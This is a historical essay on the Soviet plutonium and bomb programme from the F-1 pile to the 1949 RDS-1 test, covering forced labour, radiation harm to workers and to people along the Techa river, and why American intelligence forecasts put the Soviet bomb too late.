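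On 15 November they began the fifth pile, F-1, a sphere of graphite and uranium in a pit ten metres deep. The youngest worker who assembled it was 15. Chernyshev gives its fuel as 34.8 tonnes of uranium metal and 12.9 tonnes of uranium dioxide, which together contain about 46 tonnes of uranium. He puts the graphite at 420 tonnes, while the Kurchatov Institute gives 400 and Kovalchuk and colleagues give 450. The laboratory called the pile an "electrolyser" and uranium "silicon" in its papers.

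Kurchatov's team laid the 62nd and last layer of the F-1 reactor at two in the afternoon on 25 December 1946. From the control panel, Kurchatov withdrew the cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons. By six in the evening he had a self-sustaining reaction, which he held at a few tens of watts. Beria visited the next day. More than half of the reactor's uranium had come from abroad, although Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the reactor demonstrated the complete self-sufficiency of Soviet science and industry.

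F-1 gave the designers of the production reactor measured values where they had relied on calculation. They could also use it to check the purity of uranium and graphite and to irradiate samples of other materials. Because it had no cooling system, the operators could run it at high power only in bursts. Half an hour at its average burst power of one megawatt would have made about 0.02 grams of plutonium. The designers could not learn from F-1 how months of hot water and radiation would affect aluminium, which became the chief problem in the Urals.

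### Chelyabinsk-40 and its builders

Kurchatov started on the production reactor before F-1 was finished. He settled on the basic design, a graphite reactor cooled by water, in the summer of 1945. In December the government chose a site on Lake Kyzyl-Tash, near Kyshtym, which had plenty of cooling water, a railway and power lines, and was far from central Russia. The complex, Chelyabinsk-40, was to have three plants. Plant A was the reactor, Plant B would extract plutonium from the irradiated uranium, and Plant V would turn it into metal parts for the bomb.

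Builders began work on the reactor long before the country had enough uranium to run it. They risked finishing a reactor that would stand empty if the uranium arrived late, but waiting for the uranium, or for F-1 to prove that the principle worked, would have delayed them by a year or more.

Medvedev, working partly from interior ministry records, gives the fullest account of the workforce. Beria ordered the first 10,000 prisoners to Kyshtym in July 1946, from camps around Chelyabinsk. The camp held 20,376 by the end of 1947. In 1948 there were 45,000 builders of all kinds, including soldiers from the ministry's construction regiments. In an early Western account, *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex*, Cochran and Norris give a figure of 70,000 inmates from 12 camps. They wrote before these records were available, and their figure is more than three times the number of prisoners Medvedev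 documents.

Many of the soldiers were hardly freer than the prisoners. They had been prisoners of war in Germany or had lived under German occupation, and the authorities distrusted them for it. One of them, Anatoly Osipov, wrote forty years later that his unit had begun digging the pit for the reactor building, and that officers sorted the men by who had liberated them. Those freed by the Americans got the worst barracks, food and clothing. Those freed by the British were treated better, those freed by Soviet troops better still, and men who had never been under occupation best of all.

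Osipov also described the separation plant's chimney, which was 151 metres high. Only prisoners with sentences of 10 to 15 years worked on it, and he remembered men falling to their deaths every day. This account rests on one man's memory, and Medvedev gives no count of the deaths.

Many of the builders, like the prisoners who built Sarov, knew too much to be released. In the autumn of 1949 ships carried more than 5,000 former prisoners and construction soldiers from the atomic sites to Kolyma. One of them was I. P. Samokhvalov, whom the police had arrested for "anti-Sovietism" when he was a 15-year-old schoolboy. After serving his sentence at Chelyabinsk-40, he worked in a mine some 600 kilometres inland.

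### Reactor A

*The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) gives the most careful reconstruction of the production reactor, based on published Soviet documents and engineers' memoirs. Nikolai Dollezhal designed the reactor, called A, to produce 100 megawatts of heat. It had 1,050 tonnes of graphite with 1,149 vertical channels. The operators loaded 120 to 130 tonnes of natural uranium into all but 25 of the channels, reserving those 25 for control rods (17) and experiments (eight).

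Each fuel channel contained an aluminium tube holding a stack of uranium blocks. The blocks were cylinders about ten centimetres long, each sealed in a thin aluminium casing. Lake water flowed through the narrow gap between the blocks and the tube, carried off the heat and ran out into a basin. The graphite outside the tube had to stay dry, because water absorbs too many neutrons. To unload a channel, the operators let the blocks drop out of the bottom into a pool of water.

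At full power the reactor made about 0.1 kilograms of plutonium a day. By the end of an irradiation, each tonne of uranium held about 0.1 kilograms of plutonium. One bomb needed about 6 kilograms, which had to come from at least 60 tonnes of uranium, roughly half of the reactor's load.

Other accounts give different figures and dates. Medvedev and Chernyshev both put the load at 150 tonnes of uranium, which may be the amount planners set aside for the reactor. Medvedev's 1,124 tubes match Diakov's total minus the 25 special channels, but Cochran and Norris give 1,168 channels. Diakov dates criticality to 10 June 1948 and Medvedev to 8 June, while Chernyshev, like Cochran and Norris, dates the start of operation to 19 June. These dates probably refer to different stages of the start-up, since most of these accounts have the reactor at full power on 22 June.

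### From irradiated uranium to metal

The operators irradiated the first fuel for about 100 days, then left it under water for 30 to 40 days to let many of the most radioactive fission products decay. Without stoppages, the fuel would have been ready for the chemists by early November 1948, before Plant B opened on 22 December.

There the staff dissolved the blocks in nitric acid and separated the plutonium from the uranium and the fission products by chemical precipitation. The Radium Institute in Leningrad had developed the process under Vitaly Khlopin, with very little plutonium to test it on. As late as December 1947, a Moscow laboratory had obtained only micrograms in solution. According to Chernyshev, the factory's scale was ten billion times that of the cyclotron experiments.

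Plant B produced its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949, according to the Norwegian radiation protection authority (DSA, 2008). Plant V opened the same month to purify the concentrate and reduce it to metal, using methods that Andrei Bochvar's institute in Moscow had developed. The first plutonium metal was ready on 16 April 1949, 310 days after the reactor became critical.

Some of the plutonium went into the waste before reaching Plant V. Diakov reports that about 13 per cent was lost this way in the early 1950s, and losses from the first batches were probably at least as high.

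### The failure of January 1949

Reactor A had problems from the start. The aluminium tubes corroded, the uranium blocks swelled and split their casings, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours and dried the graphite with air. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the managers decided to replace every tube, and they shut the reactor down on 20 January.

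The operators had to remove the fuel before they could take out the tubes. Medvedev describes two ways of unloading it. They could drop the fuel blocks into the pool as usual, let them cool and send them to Plant B. This was safe for the workers, but the fall could damage the thin casings and make the blocks unfit for reuse, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium for a second load. Alternatively, workers could lift the blocks out through the top of the reactor into the central hall, sort them by hand and reload the intact ones, but after months in the reactor the blocks were highly radioactive.

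Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose to save the fuel. A. K. Kruglov, who worked at the plant at the time, later wrote that extracting the blocks was certain to irradiate the workers, and that the managers knew this. Crews worked around the clock in six-hour shifts. In 39 days they removed about 39,000 blocks and inspected each one by eye, while an aircraft factory made new tubes with an anti-corrosion coating.

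Medvedev takes these blocks to be the whole load of 150 tonnes, but at the dimensions he gives, they would have weighed about 80 tonnes at most. Either his count is too low or the operators had already removed much of the fuel. The latter fits Diakov's chronology, in which they unloaded fuel after about 100 days, in the autumn of 1948.

Kurchatov joined in the sorting. Efim Slavsky, the plant's chief engineer and later the head of the Soviet nuclear industry, recalled that Kurchatov was the first to go into the hall and examined the damaged blocks one by one. Slavsky believed that Kurchatov would have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished. Medvedev guesses that he worked two or three shifts at most. The plant's museum has a film badge of Kurchatov's that recorded 42 roentgens in a single day, but Medvedev does not give the date. A dose of 100 roentgens can cause radiation sickness.

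The reactor started again on 26 March. Diakov says the repair took about three months, but the two dates are 65 days apart.

### Harm to workers and along the Techa

Official Soviet data cited by Medvedev record 2,089 workers with radiation sickness from the years when the plant was establishing production. *Beyond Chernobyl*, a short review of Russian nuclear accidents, puts the number at more than 2,000 and adds that about 6,000 workers received over one sievert between 1946 and 1960. A sievert is 100 rem, the unit used in the older records.

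Cochran and Norris report that workers at reactor A received an average of 93.6 rem in 1949, the year of the block sorting, when the ministry's limit was about 30 rem. The average in 1951 was 113.3 rem, which Medvedev attributes to the separation plant. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people accumulated doses of around 1,000 roentgens, and that half of them were girls and young women.

These figures leave out most of the people who built the complex. Prisoners had no dosimeters, and nobody kept statistics on their illnesses. In 1951 the physician Angelina Guskova treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench beside the separation plant. The contaminated soil had given three of them acute radiation sickness, and one had received a fatal dose.

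The plant also poured its liquid waste directly into the Techa river until September 1951. Villagers downstream drank the water, gave it to their animals and used it on their gardens, and nobody told them what it contained. According to the official reports that Medvedev cites, the pollution affected 124,000 people, of whom 28,000 received high doses, up to 170 rem. Doctors recorded 935 cases of radiation sickness. The authorities moved about 8,000 people from 21 settlements, which Medvedev dates to 1955. Cochran and Norris write that some evacuations followed the 1951 discovery that radioactivity from the plant had reached the Arctic Ocean.

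Medvedev goes further than these counts and calls it beyond doubt that clearing the reactor in 1949 claimed more victims than Chernobyl. Slavsky remembered thousands of prisoners taking part, but neither man had a record of their doses or deaths. The number of prisoners in the camp fell by about 3,000 that year, and Medvedev concedes that the end of the main construction work could account for some of that. He also believes that radiation shortened the life of Kurchatov, who died in 1960 at 57. The exposure may well have contributed, but nobody can prove this in a single case. There is better evidence of radiation harm to Boris Nikitin, the scientist in charge of the separation plant, who helped to identify the damaged blocks. He developed acute and then chronic radiation sickness and died in 1952 at 46.

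The historian Kate Brown argues that accidents accompanied plutonium production from the first day, because managers saved money on training and monitoring while security officers kept workers ignorant of the dangers. The radiation doses support her claims about monitoring and safety. She also calls the result deadlier than an attack like the one on Hiroshima. That claim is much harder to test, because the surviving counts mostly record illness, not deaths.

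### How much plutonium there was

Diakov gives reactor A's output as 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 in 1949. The first figure must refer to plutonium still inside the irradiated uranium, since the project had no plutonium metal until April 1949. A processing loss of 13 per cent would have reduced the 16.5 kilograms to about 14.4. Kurchatov put the charge of the first bomb at 6.4 kilograms, so the 1948 output was enough for two bombs, with about 1.6 kilograms left over.

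On these figures, the managers could have taken the safe course in January 1949 and still had enough plutonium for the test. They may not have known this. Medvedev says that nobody could then calculate exactly how much plutonium the fuel contained, and the managers had little experience of how much the separation plant would lose. But the safe course would have prevented them from restarting the reactor soon afterwards. So the workers who sorted the blocks by hand took their radiation doses mainly for the second and later bombs.

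The dates support this reading. The first batch took 115 days from the opening of Plant B to metal. Even if fuel had left the reactor on the day it restarted, its plutonium would not have been ready until between 18 and 28 August, after 30 to 40 days of cooling and another 115 days of processing. The finished charge reached the test site on 21 August. Unless the chemists had become much faster, nearly all the plutonium in RDS-1 was made before the shutdown.

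Chernyshev states that the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949. This is possible, because the two years' output comes to about 24 kilograms after subtracting 13 per cent and the charge of the first bomb, and some of that would still have been in the reactor or the cooling pool. But Diakov gives 19 kilograms as the output of 1949 alone, and Chernyshev may have confused the two figures.

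### The test and the delay

Builders had been working since 1947 on a test site in the steppe, some 170 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk. A steel tower 37.5 metres high stood at its centre, and the army placed tanks, aircraft and live animals around it to measure the effects of the explosion. KB-11 had meanwhile set off more than 100 tonnes of explosives while developing the bomb. According to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, aircraft had also dropped versions without plutonium to check the mechanisms. The complete weapon weighed 4.7 tonnes.

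In a draft order of 18 August 1949, Kurchatov predicted an explosion equal to about 10,000 tonnes of TNT, with a one-in-ten chance of a weaker one. RDS-1 exploded at four in the morning, Moscow time, on 29 August. The first measurements, apparently based on the blast alone, suggested about 10,000 tonnes, but the official list of Soviet tests gives 22,000.

The 1946 schedule called for this test by 1 January 1948. Stalin heard a report from the project's leaders in January 1947, and the government later moved the deadlines back. According to Chernyshev, no harsh punishments followed. The test took place 606 days late, or almost 20 months, and the table divides this delay by stage.

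| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Completing and loading reactor A | 1 January to 10 June 1948 | 161 |
| Raising it to full power | 10 to 22 June 1948 | 12 |
| Irradiating and cooling the first fuel, until Plant B opened | 22 June to 22 December 1948 | 183 |
| Separating the plutonium and making the first metal | 22 December 1948 to 16 April 1949 | 115 |
| Accumulating enough metal, making the charge and preparing the test | 16 April to 29 August 1949 | 135 |

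Irradiation and cooling account for 130 to 140 of the 183 days in the third row. Stoppages for leaks or an unfinished separation plant could explain the other six or seven weeks. The shutdown of January 1949 probably delayed the first bomb only slightly, because Plant B already had fuel to process.

Most of the delay thus came after reactor A had started, in stages that the weapon bureau could not shorten. The test took place 445 days after the reactor became critical. At that pace, meeting the original deadline would have required the reactor to become critical in mid-October 1946, when Kurchatov's group in Moscow was still assembling trial piles for F-1.

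## Why American forecasts put the Soviet bomb too late

In the two years before the Soviet test, American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely year for it. The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) in the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA in 1947, made the forecasts. Many of its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked in wartime atomic intelligence under Groves. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces ORE's forecasts from 31 October 1946, when a survey of Soviet weapons gave the subject one paragraph and described its projections as "at best educated guesswork".

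| Date | Issued by | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | ORE | January 1950 | none given |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA, for President Truman | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
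| 24 August 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The CIA chaired the joint committee, whose other members came from the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to Northrup and Rock's account of how the Air Force detected the test, the Navy's director of intelligence objected that the optimistic forecast of December 1947 would lull readers into a sense of security.

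The British Joint Intelligence Committee did better. In July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, 16 months after the real date.

Groves's forecast is the one quoted most often. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon*, a blog post based on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, reports that he told Congress the Soviet Union would need twenty years. The post does not quote his words, so it is hard to know what conditions he attached to the number. It also lists predictions of 1954 from a magazine article, dates ranging from 1952 to 1970 from scientists, and the mid to late 1950s from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

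The same post credits the Air Force with getting the date right. If the Air Force ever did, it had abandoned that forecast by 1949. Air Force intelligence endorsed the CIA's dates in July 1948, and Northrup and Rock describe a chart in the Air Force's detection centre that gave 1951 as the earliest date, 1953 as the most likely and 1955 as possible. The chart was still there on the first weekend of September 1949, when a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back the first debris from the Soviet explosion. The closest documented American date is therefore January 1950, which the analysts gave in June 1947 only as a lower limit.

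ORE repeated its forecast even after the test. Burr (2019) recounts in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that on 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. On 20 September an ORE paper again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and three days later Truman announced the test. Burr (2009) describes the congressional hearing that October, where Hillenkoetter spoke of an "error of a few months". He was counting from the mid-1950 date, which fell about ten months after the test. Senator Brian McMahon then read out the other date, mid-1953.

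### Uranium as the measure of everything

American analysts had first hoped to follow the Soviet project through published papers and a few secret sources. Soviet security prevented this, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts turned instead to the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure.

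Prewar geological surveys showed no rich uranium deposits in the Soviet Union, and Britain and the United States were buying up the known supplies elsewhere through the Combined Development Trust. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Groves claimed in December 1945 to control about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. From April 1946 the United States also restricted exports of equipment that a uranium plant might need, and stopped an order for vacuum pumps that the Soviets had placed in New York. By 1948 American analysts assumed that these controls had left Soviet atomic plants short of laboratory equipment. Lowenhaupt, who worked in the American nuclear intelligence section at the time, doubts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that anyone can say how much the controls slowed the project. He thought they had at least pushed Soviet industry into making more of its own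 equipment.

The analysts were right that Soviet ore was poor. Steury says it often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, but the Central Asian ore was even poorer, averaging 0.07 per cent. Still, a country can get a lot of uranium from poor ore if it is willing to mine enough of it.

A shortage of uranium did not have to delay the first bomb either, even on the analysts' own figures. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand, containing about 436 tons of uranium, and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. Lowenhaupt gives 200 tons of uranium as the first load for two reactors like those at Hanford, the American plutonium works, and 200 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium as the low end of a reasonable yield. At that yield, 30 tons of uranium would produce the 6 kilograms of plutonium needed for a bomb. The oxide was enough for several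 bombs if the Soviet Union could turn it into metal and build a reactor.

The supply of ore mattered much more for the size of a later stockpile than for the date of the first bomb, and analysts sometimes used it to estimate the stockpile. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Hillenkoetter told Truman that Soviet ore reserves were larger than previously thought, so the CIA had raised its estimate of bomb production. The new maximum for 1955 was 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950.

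A year later the analysts had a detailed estimate of supply by country, which a State Department cover note of July 1949 summarises. They thought the Soviet Union was obtaining 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, most of it from abroad. They put Saxony's share at 250 to 400 tons and expected its deposits to run out in about a year. Wismut's mines there in fact delivered 768 tonnes of uranium in 1949, equal to about 900 tonnes of oxide. This was more than twice the analysts' highest figure for Saxony, and output was still growing.

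Soviet domestic mines produced only 38.8 tonnes of uranium in 1946, and the known producers were in Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus. This record does not support Steury's claim that the missing uranium came from the Urals. He writes that the Soviet Union was exploiting deposits there by 1946 and that Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. The Urals had the plutonium complex, which may explain the confusion.

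### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer walked into an American office in Berlin and reported that a former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. He believed the calcium was for slowing neutrons. Lowenhaupt's section knew it was for making uranium metal, because Riehl's team had used calcium that way at Auer during the war and was now working for the Soviet Union.

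By mid-January the Americans had confirmed that the order was for 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to remove impurities. They then checked whether so much pure calcium could have another use. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Wartime Germany had used about five tons a month in radio tubes, at only 95 per cent purity, and more in alloys for railway bearings, but nobody in German industry had needed distilled calcium on this scale.

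The supply of calcium limits how much uranium metal can be made. In the reaction with uranium tetrafluoride, 80 tons of calcium can produce at most 238 tons of uranium, or almost three tons per ton of calcium. Actual yields are lower because some calcium is lost in distillation and the process needs more than the theoretical minimum. Lowenhaupt estimated that 30 tons of raw calcium a month would leave 25 tons after distillation, enough to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal.

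In July 1947 a source inside the Bitterfeld plant produced shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal. American chemists analysed samples and found the metal pure enough for a reactor. British intelligence recruited an agent who supplied monthly shipment figures, box by box. The British and Americans planned to sabotage the calcium by contaminating it with boron enriched in boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, but distillation at Bitterfeld stopped before the agent could act.

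In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts concluded that the calcium pointed to two reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They set this conclusion aside because such a project would have needed more ore than they estimated the Soviets had. Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. His colleagues had not considered that the ore estimate might be wrong. They faced the same conflict in mid-1949, when the accumulated calcium was enough to make roughly 1,500 tons of uranium metal but the ore estimate allowed only 850, or 1,320 at most. They assumed a single large reactor.

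The calcium was evidence of plans and capacity, and a much better guide than the geology to where the project was heading. It would have been a misleading measure of current output, because the mines under Soviet control produced only about 20 tonnes of uranium a month in 1947. They passed 60 tonnes a month in 1949.

The analysts also inferred from the sequence of orders that the Soviet government had decided around January 1946 to use the industry of the occupied countries for its atomic project. Kurchatov's notes of his meeting with Stalin on 25 January 1946 record such an instruction.

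### The American project as a clock

Lowenhaupt says the engineers in his section made a forecast as they would for a construction job, by working out the shortest possible time and then judging how much the work was likely to be delayed. They based the shortest time on American experience.

The first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, 957 days after the first American reactor started on 2 December 1942. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had enough uranium metal for only a very small reactor of the 1942 type. The "absolute lower limit" of January 1950 came from assuming that the Soviet Union would proceed from there at the American pace, which would put its first bomb 957 days after 1 June 1947, on 13 January 1950.

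In 1948 and 1949, American analysts dated the first Soviet reactor to mid or late 1947. If it had started in mid-November 1947, and the Soviets had then taken as long as the Americans to get from first reactor to first bomb test, the test would have come in mid-1950, the analysts' new earliest date. But the reactor, F-1, had been running since 25 December 1946. Counted from that day, the American interval ends on 8 August 1949, three weeks before RDS-1 exploded. The Soviet interval was 978 days, about 32 months.

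This agreement is partly luck. The Soviet project took only 17 months to go from its first reactor, F-1, to its first production reactor, against 22 in the United States, because construction in the Urals had begun before F-1 was finished. It then lost this lead by taking almost 15 months to reach a test, against less than ten for the Americans. An analyst with the right starting date would have reached the right answer without knowing about either difference.

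The Bitterfeld files contained a clue to when the F-1 reactor started. In November 1946 the Soviet customers sent purity requirements calculated from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt's section attributed the change to experiments on a partial model of a reactor. Years later he learned when F-1 had started and realised that the new requirements had come from a working reactor.

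A late starting date explains why the earliest forecast was wrong by five to ten months, but not why the analysts then added another three years to reach mid-1953. They had heard that the Soviet project was in trouble, and in July 1948 the CIA told Truman that slow progress had alarmed the top Soviet leadership the summer before. This was very likely true, but the leadership had been expecting a test by January 1948, and a project could be well behind that schedule and still keep up with the American one.

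Heavy water was another reason for expecting a later date. By July 1949 the joint committee had what the State Department note calls definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make it, but not even a rumour of graphite pure enough for a reactor. The committee calculated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if it relied on heavy water alone. It did not rule out graphite, and it kept mid-1950 as the earliest date partly because it had evidence of a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. But according to the note, the Soviet Union might have built the plant before it had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. In fact, Plant B, which extracted plutonium, had been working for six months by then.

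### Mobilisation, attention and coordination

The earliest dates in the forecasts were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could match the pace of an American wartime crash programme. This does not fit the common explanation that the forecasters discounted the Soviet state's power to mobilise people and industry. According to the State Department note, the estimates also allowed for Soviet scientists solving their remaining problems reasonably quickly, because military planners wanted to be on the safe side.

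American analysts expected poor ore and export controls to delay the bomb by years, which may explain why their most probable date was too late. The Soviet government responded to these obstacles with forced labour, requisitioned factories and an unlimited budget. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) attributed the Soviet success to the project's "top priority". This suggests that earlier forecasts had underestimated the project's priority, though the memorandum does not say what priority they had assumed.

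Even the Saxon mines are an ambiguous case. The analysts did not foresee that Wismut would employ some 200,000 people, but they also misjudged the geology. The Soviet Union misjudged it too, and its own later estimate of East German reserves was far too low.

Steury gives more weight to failures inside American intelligence. His strongest point is that analysts neglected the Bitterfeld evidence. He suggests that analysts trained as scientists trusted geological data more than agents' reports. In September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, similarly complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" and blamed estimates of Soviet ore that rested entirely on prewar geology. If the analysts had believed the evidence about calcium, they would have expected a bigger programme and had less reason to add three years. They would still have needed to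 know when the F-1 reactor started up to get the earliest date right.

Steury also points to poor coordination, which an official committee had criticised early in 1949. ORE's paper of 20 September is hard to explain any other way. But better coordination would not have corrected the forecast itself, because the State, Army and Air Force intelligence offices and the Atomic Energy Commission had all agreed to the dates sent to Truman.

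His suggestion that ORE paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb is less convincing. None of its roughly 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the bomb, and its managers were busy with Berlin and Italy. Yet the nuclear specialists issued their own regular reports, and Lowenhaupt's colleagues spent years on a single chemical. The neglect was more serious in budgets and organisation. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, argues that the United States dismantled an effective wartime service and rebuilt it without urgency because officials assumed they had years to spare. The resulting poor intelligence then led to forecasts that confirmed the assumption. For example, Northrup and Rock report that on 12 September 1949, when American laboratories already had debris from the Soviet test, a Defense Department panel recommended cutting the budget for detecting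 nuclear tests to less than the Air Force had already committed.

Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* also cites two analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, who attributed the American astonishment to a general belief that Soviet work had begun only after the war. The public may have believed this, but the CIA presumed in its October 1949 memorandum that the work had begun in 1943.

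### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The forecasters also made no allowance for the help the Soviet project got from espionage. ORE believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying and, according to Steury, the CIA still held this view in July 1950, five months after the arrest of Fuchs. Burr, citing Holloway, estimates that espionage saved the project a year or two.

The captured German uranium is usually said to have saved the Soviets a year. The estimate comes from Khariton, who attributed it to Kurchatov. Oleynikov takes it to mean a year saved for the whole project, while Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that it meant a year saved in building the first experimental reactor, F-1. Holloway's narrower version is easier to believe. F-1 depended heavily on captured uranium, but by the time reactor A was ready to load, the mines were producing enough to have replaced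 at least part of it.

Nobody seems to have quantified the value of knowing that a bomb would work, which Steury calls incalculable. That knowledge let the Soviet leadership commit to enormous plants before its own physicists had a working reactor, and it reduced the risk that the whole effort would fail for some unknown reason.

These savings cannot validly be added together. Adding one year for uranium and one or two for espionage would put an unaided Soviet test between August 1951 and August 1952, which would make the American forecasts look almost reasonable.

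Much of the work went on in parallel. Suppose that without the German uranium the plutonium would have been ready a year later, and that without espionage the bomb design would have been ready two years later. Losing both would delay the test by about two years rather than three, because the designers would have been working while the miners dug. The delay would be shorter if the design had originally been due to be finished before the plutonium was ready.

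The time saved by espionage also overlaps with the time saved by knowing that the method was sound, because spies told Kurchatov in 1943 that an American graphite reactor had worked. Hiroshima and the Smyth report then made the same knowledge public. Any estimate of how much time espionage saved therefore depends on whether the Soviet Union would still have had that knowledge without spies.

Finally, the forecasters had probably counted some of the German uranium already. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of oxide in hand, far more than Soviet mines could have supplied by June 1947. Excusing another year of the forecast's error because of captured uranium would count the same material twice.
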